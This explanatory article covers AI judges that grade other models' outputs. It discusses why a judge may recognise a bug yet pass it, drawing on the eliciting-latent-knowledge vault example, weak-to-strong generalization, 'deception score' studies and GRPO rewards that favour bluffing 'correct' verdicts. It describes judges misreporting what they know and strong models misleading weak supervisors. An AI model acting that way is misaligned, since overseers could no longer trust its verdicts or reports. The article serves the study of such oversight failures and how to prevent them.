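# Capability and honesty in AI judges: recognising a misleading answer and reporting it

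## What is an AI judge, and what must it do to catch a misleading answer?

An AI judge is a model that evaluates the output of other models. It may give a chatbot's answer a mark out of ten, choose the better of two summaries, or pass or fail a computer program. The judge is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Such a model has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives.

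Developers turned to such judges because the alternatives were costly or crude. Human experts can weigh a whole answer in its context, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that they are expensive, hard to scale up and not always consistent with one another. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap and consistent, but they count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, so a summary that reuses the right words but reverses the conclusion can still score well. A language model assesses the text more as an expert would, at a cost closer to that of a metric. Models in this role are also called graders, verifiers, critics and reward models, among other names, and "AI judge" covers them all.

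### What goes in and what comes out

An AI judge is a language model that receives material to evaluate and instructions for evaluating it. Gu and colleagues write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material, C is its context (the instructions and sometimes an earlier conversation), ⊕ joins the two into one prompt, and E is the evaluation that the model P generates. Only the instructions are specific to judging. The evaluation is generated text like any other, and it may leave out some of what the model has worked out about x.

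*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives a typical prompt for an AI judge. The prompt describes the model as an expert evaluator, presents a question and a response, and includes an instruction to analyse the response step by step before rating it from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In one variant, the judge compares two responses and chooses the better one. Another adds a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Many prompts also contain a rubric, a list of criteria that defines what each rating means.

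An AI judge's verdict is the final score, label or preference it returns. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes scores, rankings and selections of the best candidates, and a plain yes or no is also common. Some judges also write down their reasoning, which is separate from the verdict and can conflict with it. For example, the model grader documented in OpenAI's *Graders* returns a list of reasoning steps and a number, but only the number counts as the reward. Such a judge could describe a serious fault in its reasoning and still return a high score.

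### How a verdict becomes a reward

Developers use AI judges to train new models as well as to grade finished ones. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. A short script can compute the reward for a sum with a known answer. For an essay or medical advice, which no script can grade in this way, developers often use a judge's score as the reward.

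OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service that the company is winding down, describes a repeating cycle. The system generates several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and an update shifts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) towards the higher-scoring answers. In the guide's example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy, and a second model acts as judge, using a rubric to set part of the reward. The policy covers encryption of stored data but doesn't mention data in transit. An answer that claims that both are encrypted earns 0.5, while one that confirms the first and asks for a review of the second earns the full 1.0. The rubric works only if the judge notices that the policy doesn't cover data in transit.

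*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) explains that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces the answers above that average. Suppose a model writes four programs for one task and the judge passes three of them. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, the average is 0.75. Each passing program is 0.25 above the average and is reinforced, while the failing one is 0.75 below it and is discouraged. If one of the three has a bug that the verdict does not mention, it is reinforced as strongly as the two sound ones. If programs with that bug are easier to write than sound ones, the reward does not discourage the model from writing more of them.

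The optimizer is the model under training or, more generally, any model or search process that training or selection pushes towards good verdicts. Selection alone is enough, since a developer can generate a hundred programs and keep the one with the highest score without changing any weights. Exploitation means earning a good verdict with an output that does not deserve it. The optimizer does not need a plan to deceive, because the process keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why.

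*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an equation. The judge's score is the true quality of the output, plus a term for the judge's biases (such as favouring long answers or answers that praise themselves), plus random noise. Reward hacking, the paper's name for exploitation during training, occurs when the bias term keeps rising while true quality stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe true quality directly. OpenAI advises comparing the model grader's marks with those of human experts, and suspecting what it calls grader hacking when the grader's marks are high and the experts' are low. This comparison can reveal undeserved marks, but it doesn't show whether the judge missed the faults or saw them and passed the output anyway.

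### A program that passes its tests

A bug in Java's standard library shows the difference. The library's binary search, written by Joshua Bloch, finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. In a 2006 post, *Extra, Extra*, Bloch reported that the code had contained a bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The code found the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and dividing by two. A Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and in a list of roughly a billion entries or more the sum can pass that limit and turn negative, which makes the program fail. On lists of ordinary size it works correctly. Bloch had inherited the mistake, which also appeared in a well-known textbook whose author had proved the program correct and tested it.

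Suppose a model in training writes this function and a judge must call it either "correct" or "buggy", the two verdicts Bottman and Oblomkov use in their experiments. A judge can support "buggy" with a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which anyone can check by running it, but passing tests does not prove "correct" unless the tests cover every possible input. The binary search passes its tests, so they cannot show that a judge is wrong to call it correct.

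To catch the bug, the judge must first recognise the flaw and then report it. Recognising the flaw means having the information that the sum can overflow, as shown by some stated test. One such test is to ask a neutral question separately from the verdict, such as "What does this function do on a list of two billion entries?" Another is to use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Reporting the flaw means giving a verdict that reflects what the judge recognises, in this case by answering "buggy".

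A judge that doesn't know about integer limits calls the function correct, and a judge that can explain the overflow accurately when asked may do the same. Both verdicts lead to the same reward, but the remedies differ. Better knowledge of Java, or a tool for running code, would help the first judge but do little for the second, which already had the information. The reporting gap is the share of recognised flaws that the verdict leaves out, whatever the cause. One possible cause is the rubric. If the instructions ask only whether the function passes the supplied tests, "correct" is the right answer and the bug goes unreported. Other causes lie in how the judge was trained, and a good deal of research concerns latent knowledge, which is information that a model holds and uses internally but does not state.

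### Honesty and accuracy

The two steps match an older distinction between honesty and accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines this distinction in terms of the truth, the model's belief and the model's statement. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth, and honest when its statement matches its belief. It lies when it states something other than its belief, intending the listener to accept it. *Truthful AI* (2021) similarly distinguishes an honest system, which avoids asserting anything it does not believe, from a truthful one, which mostly avoids stating falsehoods. An ignorant judge that calls the binary search correct can therefore be honest, because it is stating what it believes.

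Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The answers must agree because a model that answers at random has no belief to contradict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates dishonesty (stating what the system assesses as false) from incompetence (stating a falsehood that the system assesses as true), and notes that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. A claim that a judge "knew" about a bug is therefore only as reliable as the test used to determine what the judge believed.

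Honesty also requires a judge to call a program sound when it believes the program is sound. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Verdict* that, on a test set made up entirely of faulty programs, a judge could reject everything and reach perfect accuracy without finding a single bug. Their benchmark for code judges therefore mixes good and bad programs. In use, a wrong acceptance can end work on a program before anyone repairs it, and a wrong rejection can throw away a correct solution.

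Answers that consist of code are relatively easy to check, because one failing input is enough to show that the code is wrong. For questions of value, the standard for judging an answer is itself in doubt. One proposed standard is idealized approval, meaning what people would approve of if they were fully informed and had reflected.

### The arithmetic of a catch

The two steps combine in a short formula. Let q be the share of bad outputs whose flaw the judge recognises, and h the share of those recognised flaws that it reports. Let g be the share of the unrecognised ones that it flags anyway, by luck or because it objects to something harmless. Then

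share of bad outputs flagged = q·h + (1 − q)·g

The reporting gap is 1 − h. In an invented example to show how the formula behaves, a judge with q = 0.6, h = 0.5 and g = 0.05 evaluates 100 programs, all with a hidden bug.

| What happens to the buggy program | Formula | Programs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge recognises the bug and answers "buggy" | q·h | 30 |
| Judge recognises the bug and answers "correct" | q·(1 − h) | 30 |
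| Judge misses the bug and answers "buggy" anyway | (1 − q)·g | 2 |
| Judge misses the bug and answers "correct" | (1 − q)·(1 − g) | 38 |

The judge recognises 60 of the bugs but flags only 32 programs and passes the other 68. Someone who sees only the verdicts might conclude that it understands about a third of the bugs.

If the developer replaces the judge with a more knowledgeable one that recognises 95% of the bugs and reports those it recognises at the same rate as before, the share flagged rises from 32% to about 48%. If the developer instead keeps the old judge and gets it to report 95% of the bugs it recognises, the share rises to 59%. Near the starting point, each extra percentage point of recognition adds h − g, or 0.45 of a point, to the share flagged, and each extra point of reporting adds q, or 0.6 of a point. Better recognition alone cannot raise the share above 50%, because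 a judge that recognised every bug would still report only half of them.

The quantities q and h may not move independently, in which case a more knowledgeable judge can flag fewer misleading answers. If q rises to 0.95 while h falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the judge flags about 29% of them, fewer than its less knowledgeable predecessor. With q at 0.95, h must stay above about 0.33 for the judge to flag more than its predecessor did.

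Raising g is an easy but bad way to improve the total. At g = 0.5, with q and h at their original values, the judge flags 50% of the buggy programs, slightly more than it did after the gain in knowledge. But a program whose bug the judge cannot see looks much like a sound one to it, so it would probably flag about half of the sound programs too. An evaluation must therefore report the share of good outputs wrongly flagged as well as the share of bad outputs caught, because the second figure alone does not distinguish this judge from a better one.

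There is some reason to expect q to grow as models improve, since recognising an overflow takes knowledge and careful reasoning, which are both part of what people mean by capability. The formula does not imply the same for h, so it remains to ask what determines h and whether it rises with capability.

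## Why might training teach a judge to say what its trainers believe?

Training partly determines h, the share of recognised flaws that a judge reports. A judge learns from examples in which a person has decided the right verdict. If that person sometimes misses a flaw, training rewards the judge for agreeing with the person even when the person is wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through a detailed version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Their example is a vault with a camera, but the argument applies to judges with few changes.

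### The vault and the camera

The vault holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators for stopping robbers. The actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs them. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People rate how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences for one with a high predicted rating. The search is an optimizer, and the model that predicts the ratings acts as its judge.

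Some of the sequences that rate well keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whatever happens in the room. A person watching the video can't tell these apart, but the predictor's internal computation must differ between them, because the predictor couldn't work out what a rigged camera will show unless its computation reflected the rigging. Christiano and colleagues mean this when they say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on informal signs, such as a feature of the predictor's computation that tracks the fact closely and improves its predictions.

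More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough search might find plans that defeat every sensor, and the owner would be in a permanent arms race with the vault's own control system. The authors would prefer to ask the system whether the diamond is still in the room. An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the plan fooled the cameras.

### Two reporters with the same loss

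To get such answers, the authors attach a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation about what is happening to answer questions in ordinary language. The reporter needs training examples with known answers, and people can supply these only for situations they understand. The plan is therefore to train it on easy cases, such as a weak AI operating the vault, where any tampering is obvious to the people watching. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when the tampering is no longer obvious.

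Whether training does this depends on what the reporter learns to do. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor fixes the values it has observed and infers probabilities for the rest. They suppose that the people who write the training answers also use a Bayes net, but with different variables.

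A direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into the variables people use, then answers from those. A person may think of the diamond's location as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor may have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of the person's descriptions covers it. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

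On the training questions, people's conclusions are true, so the two reporters give identical answers. They therefore have the same loss, the number that training reduces by adjusting the model, and the data don't favour either one. Their answers differ later, when a stronger system finds a plan that would fool a viewer. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe, so a search that relies on the human simulator can again favour plans that tamper with the camera.

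### From the vault to the judge

An AI judge combines the predictor and the reporter in one model. It does the predictor's job when it works out what a program does, and its verdict corresponds to the reporter's answer. A judge that has found the overflow in Java's binary search can base its verdict on that, or it can give the verdict of a person who ran the tests and saw them pass.

In the vault argument, the training answers are perfect, so a judge that reports what it knows and a human simulator score equally well. If labellers miss flaws, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues note. Suppose, as an invented example, that people label 100 programs to train a judge. Forty contain a bug, and the labellers catch 30 of the bugs.

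| Programs | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 sound programs | correct | correct | correct |
| 30 with a bug the labellers see | buggy | buggy | buggy |
| 10 with a bug the labellers miss | correct | buggy | correct |
| Verdicts that match the label | | 90 | 100 |

During training, the direct translator is marked wrong on exactly the ten programs whose bugs it recognises but the labellers miss. A judge that recognises only the 30 bugs the labellers see, and reports them all, has q = 0.75 and h = 1. If the developer replaces it with a model that recognises all 40 and trains that model until it matches the labels, q rises to 1 and h falls to 0.75. Both judges flag the same 30 programs. The new judge reports none of the ten extra bugs it recognises, so the reporting gap grows from 0 to 25%.

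This only happens if the judge can tell which bugs the labellers will miss. If labellers caught three bugs in four and missed the rest at random, the judge's best guess at the label would be "buggy" for every bug it found, and it would flag all 40. The best guess becomes "correct" for any kind of bug that labellers miss more than half the time, which probably includes the overflow in the binary search. A more capable judge is likely to be better at spotting the overflow and also at predicting that the labeller will miss it. Language models have had plenty of practice at this sort of prediction, because they learn from human text to predict what people will write.

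Christiano and colleagues treat labelling errors as a smaller difficulty than the tie. They reason that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm. They suggest penalising an answer only when another is clearly better, having an AI critic point out how the labeller might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels with an unusually large influence on what the reporter learns. The binary search bug went undetected for a long time, which suggests that people who label programs by reading them are unlikely to get near one error in 10,000.

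### Penalties for the wrong reporter, and how each one fails

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* tests proposals through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. One coherent counterexample is enough to defeat the proposal.

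Better labels reduce the number of flaws a judge learns to pass over, but they don't change what it learns to do with the remaining ones. A person who has planned a trick with the vault can label it correctly even when an observer would be fooled. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks for every trick a person could have devised. AI assistants might teach the labellers new science, but the reporter could then simulate a better-informed person and fail only on tricks that this person would also miss.

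Other proposals keep the labels and add a penalty to the loss that should fall more heavily on the human simulator, such as a penalty for complexity. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the translator needs only definitions of human concepts in terms of the predictor's variables, which ought to be shorter. But those definitions get longer as the predictor grows, with no obvious limit, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Imagined inhabitants see only counts of living cells and think in terms of objects that move or sit still. As the objects get larger, the inhabitants' rules for the objects' behaviour lengthen slowly, but the translator must store the exact pattern of cells in each object, which grows in proportion to the number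 of cells. With large enough objects, the translator may be more complex than the simulator.

A penalty for computation can favour the translator, because the simulator must run through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while the translator can often look up something that the predictor has already inferred. The penalty can fail when the training questions take little reasoning. Simulating a person then takes little computation however large the predictor is, while translating from an enormous predictor takes much more. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats this counterexample as less decisive than the one against a complexity penalty, and leaves open whether a cleverly chosen training set could give the translator a lasting advantage.

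They also consider penalising reporters that wait for the predictor's final result, because the simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor calculates last. The breaker imagines a robber who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will steal it. A reporter penalised for waiting can therefore answer "safe" before the predictor has determined what happens to the diamond.

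Consistency is the most intuitive of these tests to apply to a judge. Two situations may be almost identical except that tampering is visible in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator reports the tampering in the first and denies it in the second, and people could find this suspicious without knowing the truth about either. An experiment on judges could put the same bug in two programs and supply a test that exposes it for only one of them. The counterexample is a reporter that learns to appear consistent under whatever checks people can apply. The authors suspect that some set of false answers would always pass, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. For a very complex predictor, finding these answers might take less work than translating what the predictor knows. The authors call this argument far from watertight.

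The Alignment Research Center then invited other people to propose methods. It received 197 proposals in two months, according to its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past all the counterexamples published up to then. The Center gives a new counterexample for each family of winning proposals.

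Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. True answers should carry more of the necessary information than simulated opinions. But a reporter could encode this information in false answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and those answers would still help the second AI.

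Others proposed training a reporter on a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and penalising large changes in the reporter from one to the next. The first predictor would be simple enough that translating it honestly would be easier than simulating people, and small updates would keep the reporter honest. The Alignment Research Center connects this to a common view among machine-learning researchers, that a system made honest early in training will stay honest because honesty takes the smaller update. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of predicting with no intermediate steps from the old one. Translating the new mode would need new machinery, and simulating people might need a smaller addition, so the reporter could end up translating some of what the predictor has worked out and simulating people on the rest. A judge trained this way could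 report familiar kinds of flaw faithfully but follow its labellers on the kinds it had learned to recognise most recently.

Some entries required several reporters to agree. This helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training favours human simulators, the simulators will also agree with one another. The same objection applies to a panel of judges trained on the same labels.

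### Is the truth easier to learn?

The counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it will. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer harder ones honestly. The predictor has already built up an understanding of the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

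Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) make a more specific version of this reply for language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They argue that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked for. The labels only have to indicate which of the things it already represents it should output, and flawed labels might be good enough for that. But the model has also learned a great deal about what people say when they are mistaken. Experiments are needed to determine whether training finds the truth or the labeller's opinion more easily.

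Another reply is that the standard of proof may be higher than some developers need. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the model happens to reason, because they fear that methods suited to human-level systems will fail soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and no time to develop others. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that such a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The developer of a code judge may not need one. A method that would fail on some conceivable model is still useful if it works on the model at hand and the developer can confirm this on programs with known bugs. Where nobody knows the right answer, the developer cannot check the method this way, and a demand for guarantees is easier to understand.

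### Strong models trained on weak labels

Burns and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, ran an experiment that replaces the fallible person with a fallible model. They train a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples, mistakes included. They then train a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Another copy of the large model, trained on correct labels, gives a ceiling. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

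performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student that perfectly imitates its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if its labels had been correct scores 1. In a small test with image classifiers, the supervisor was right on 56.6% of images, the student on 64.2%, and a model trained on correct labels on 74.9%. The student therefore recovered about 41% of the gap between the supervisor and that model, a score of about 0.41.

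The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 standard language tasks, a GPT-4-level student typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of the far smaller GPT-2. When the two models differed most in size, adding a loss term that rewards the student for trusting its own confident predictions, even when they contradict the label, raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. These students were not purely simulating the small model, which played the human's role here.

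The result was much weaker on the task closest to judging. Some of the students were reward models, which learn from comparisons between chatbot replies to predict which one people prefer. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Preliminary training on the text of the replies, without any preferences, raised that share by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The experiment did not include training a chatbot against any of these reward models, so it does not show how well they hold up when a chatbot is rewarded for exploiting their mistakes.

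Burns and colleagues also looked for the human simulator directly. On all three kinds of task (the third was chess puzzles), students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. When the gap in ability was large, a student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. If that trend held for judges, more capable ones would pick up fewer of their labellers' blind spots.

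There are reasons not to rely on a student doing better than its supervisor. In a further test on science questions, the student did hardly better than its supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors perfectly. When the same number of errors were introduced at random, the student did much better than its labels. This fits the example of the 100 programs, where the judge learns predictable misses but not random ones. The paper notes that its set-up may make the problem look easier than it is, because a large model has never learned to imitate small models and may find their errors hard to predict, whereas a model trained on human text has had a lot of practice imitating people.

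The student may also retain information that its answers don't reflect. Burns and colleagues trained a student on weak labels, then fitted a probe to its activations using correct labels. Averaged over a subset of the language tasks, the probe was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than students trained only on weak labels. A probe on the model before weak-label training reached 72%, and full training on correct labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the activations, though the student's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. Because the probe learned from correct labels, its success doesn't prove that the student used the information, which is a general difficulty with such tests.

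### What later studies found

The 2023 experiments used models that later systems have surpassed, so their percentages are of historical interest. Follow-up work has mostly tried to explain when the effect occurs. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the student's errors in classification tasks and traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, with confidence that matches how often it is right, and training must stop before the student overfits to the supervisor's labels. For numerical predictions, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree, and a student that learns to agree perfectly gains nothing.

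In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied where a student's mistakes fall when training also pushes it towards something else, a question that matters more for judges. In their first experiments the models are judges that compare two replies to a prompt and predict which is the harmless one. A model counts as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer with at least 75% confidence.

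The researchers trained a strong student on a weak supervisor's labels alone, then trained it again with a competing aim. In one version, whenever the student already preferred the harmful reply, the loss rewarded it for preferring that reply more strongly. In the other, the student also learned from 4,000 examples about helpfulness. The researchers then collected the cases that the student got right after the first round and wrong after the second. Ideally, these would be cases that neither model knew. The "deception score" is the share of them that the strong model knew and the weak one did not, where the supervisor is least able to notice a problem.

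In the judging experiments, all the scores were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. The scores rose as the student became more capable relative to its supervisor. Some of this rise is automatic, because a stronger student knows more cases that its supervisor doesn't, so more of its mistakes will fall among those cases by chance. But when Yang and colleagues plotted the score and the share of such cases for one supervisor, the score grew faster. They concluded that stronger models are more inclined to deceive weak ones.

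The word "deceive" is too strong for this measurement, which records where errors occur but not why. A supervisor is by definition unsure in the cases it doesn't know, so its labels there probably influence the student less or are more often wrong, and a competing aim can more easily override them. A student could therefore score high without any information about what its supervisor can see. The researchers found a similar pattern without a competing aim, and they acknowledge that in that case they cannot separate active deception from the ordinary effect of wrong labels. The practical result is much the same either way, because the judge passes harmful replies that a model of its ability could have recognised and its labellers would have missed.

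Yang and colleagues tried two remedies, in experiments where the student learned only from which reply the supervisor preferred. The first was to train the student only on labels that were both correct and confident, which did not lower the deception score. This is not very surprising if weak resistance is the cause, because the filter removes nearly all the labels where the supervisor's confidence is low. The second was to have the weak model train a model of intermediate ability, which then trained the student. This consistently lowered the scores but left a good part of the problem. The intermediate model can judge some cases that the weak one can't, so fewer mistakes go unnoticed. In earlier experiments by Burns and colleagues, the same method helped with chess, helped only slightly on language tasks and did not help the reward models.

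## When does a reward pay a judge to pass a flaw it can see?

A reward gives a judge an incentive to pass a flaw when answering "correct" scores higher on average than answering "buggy" for a program the judge could show to be broken. How often this happens depends on how developers train the judge and what they reward.

### What judges are paid for

Many judges are ordinary chatbots with a judging prompt and no special training in judging. Their habits come from general preference training, which rewards replies that a reward model predicts people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this training rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct, and that reward models give lower scores to replies that decline to answer. The argument concerns chatbots that answer questions, and it is only an inference that they carry the same habits into judging.

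Other judges learn by imitating labelled verdicts. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a large model write several judgments of each labelled item. Each judgment discusses the user's request and the strengths and weaknesses of two replies, then names the better reply. The researchers kept only the judgments that agreed with the label and trained smaller models on them, together with other data. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks for judges rose from about 57 to 72 out of 100.

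The filter checks only the final choice. If the label favours a reply with a flaw that the labeller missed, the filter discards every judgment that rejected the reply because of the flaw. It keeps judgments that overlooked the flaw, as well as any that listed it under "weaknesses" but still preferred the reply. A judge trained to imitate judgments of the second kind practises noticing a flaw and disregarding it in the verdict.

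A third method is reinforcement learning on agreement with a label, where a verdict scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. (Zhang and colleagues approximate this by giving the verdict extra weight in the judgments they keep.) A human simulator would also score well on agreement, so this reward has the weakness described in the previous section. It also doesn't reward checking. Deng and colleagues tried it on a 35-billion-parameter code judge that could run programs before deciding. About 85% of the training programs were faulty, so the judge could get most of the reward by rejecting everything. Its use of tools fell from 4.9 calls per attempt to fewer than one, and it learned to reject too much. Its training reward went up, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. If most of the training programs had been sound, the same reward would have favoured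 passing them without reading them.

### No credit for doubt

Agreement rewards also discourage a judge from admitting that it is unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about models that answer questions. If a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. In the tenth, a language model marks chat replies out of ten, using a rubric that may still rank "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains falsehoods.

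Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the binary search is broken, and the labels are accurate. Answering "correct" earns 0.6 on average, "buggy" earns 0.4 and "uncertain" earns nothing. The judge gets the highest average reward by simply answering "correct", so the developer isn't told that there may be a bug.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated openly in the instructions. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model with confidence c expects

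c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. The judge with 60% confidence in "correct" would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 from saying so, and would do better to answer "uncertain". The developer could then send the program to a person.

This scoring encourages the judge to reveal its doubts, provided the developer knows the right answers. It does not solve the problem of rewarding the judge for calling a program "correct" when it can demonstrate a bug in it.

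### A price for each verdict

Bottman and Oblomkov study such a reward. A verdict of "buggy" must come with a counterexample, and it earns r if a checker confirms that the program fails on that input and 0 otherwise. The reward gives b for a verdict of "correct" without any check. An ordinary test-based reward does the same for every bug the tests miss. The paper calls "correct" on a buggy program a bluff, and "buggy" with a counterexample an attempt.

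One program in their experiments should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9. Before reinforcement learning, one model's most likely answer is that the program is correct, but three of eight sampled answers contain a valid counterexample. The model can find the bug, and training can make it do so more or less often.

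Let p be the share of the model's attempts that contain a valid counterexample. An attempt earns pr on average, and a bluff always earns b. In a GRPO group of n answers to one buggy program, of which k are bluffs, the expected average reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting it gives

- expected advantage of a bluff = ((n − k)/n)·(b − pr)
- expected advantage of an attempt = (k/n)·(pr − b)

In a group that contains both attempts and bluffs, GRPO favours the attempts if pr is greater than b and the bluffs if it is smaller. The number of bluffs affects only how strong the preference is. The baseline prediction is therefore that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1.

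Suppose the model can prove the bug seven times in ten (p = 0.7) and r = 1. With b = 0.5, the ratio is 1.4. In a group of eight answers with two bluffs, the average reward is 0.65, so attempts average 0.05 above it and bluffs 0.15 below. With b = 0.8, the ratio is 0.875 and the average reward is 0.725. Attempts now average 0.025 below it and bluffs 0.075 above, so the reward trains the model to answer "correct" even though it can usually prove the bug.

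The same comparison covers "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses λ points, adding λ to every reward doesn't affect training, because GRPO uses only differences from the average. "I don't know" then always scores λ, a right answer scores 1 + λ, and a wrong answer scores 0. The break-even penalty is λ = p/(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. This is the formula of Kalai and colleagues with accuracy in place of the confidence threshold.

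### The pull of sound programs

The baseline leaves out the sound programs, on which "correct" is the right verdict and "buggy" earns nothing. Training on those programs pushes the model towards "correct", and because the same weights produce every verdict, some of this push carries over to the buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a corrected condition for a training step to make the model more honest:

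p̃·r/b > 1 + κ

The term κ measures the push from the sound programs relative to the push from the buggy ones. For code it is

κ = s·(W_sound/W_buggy)

Each W adds up v(1 − v) over the programs of its class, where v is the probability that the model calls the program buggy. A program that always gets the same verdict contributes 0, because GRPO has no difference in verdicts to reinforce, and a program that is called buggy half the time contributes 1/4. The coupling s compares how far an update on a sound program moves the verdict on a buggy one with how far an update on another buggy program moves it. It is 0 if the verdicts on sound and buggy programs move independently and 1 if the model treats all programs alike. p̃ is p with each program weighted by v(1 − v), so it reflects the programs on which the verdict still varies.

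For one of their code models, the researchers measured s = 0.89 and a ratio of 1.04 between the two W terms, which gives κ of about 0.92. For the other, κ was 0.98. Converting p̃ back to p implies that honesty should rise from the first step only if pr/b is above about 2.1.

In the example with b = 0.5, the ratio of 1.4 passes the baseline test but fails this one, so a model with similar couplings should become less honest at first. As training continues, the model settles on "correct" for the sound programs, their W shrinks, and κ falls towards zero. The outcome then depends on how pr compares with b, as long as the model still makes some attempts. Avoiding the early drop in honesty would require b to be below about 0.33.

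The derivation assumes that each training step is small and replaces the couplings between individual programs with averages. It predicts the direction of a step, but the researchers needed experiments to find out where full training runs end up.

### What the runs showed

The experiments covered seven conditions. The code experiments used Python functions with one small change that makes them fail, mixed in equal numbers with the originals. Two models, with 3 and 3.8 billion parameters, learned the format from examples before reinforcement learning began. Most of the other runs used logic puzzles in a simple language called Datalog, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Answering "derivable" earns b even without a proof, and answering "underivable" earns r if the model lists everything that does follow. Researchers can generate any number of these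 puzzles and check both verdicts exactly. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on puzzles with proofs two or three levels deep. In some runs it first went through "sharpening", a round of training that rewards only verified answers and so raises p. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did school mathematics with the option to answer "I don't know".

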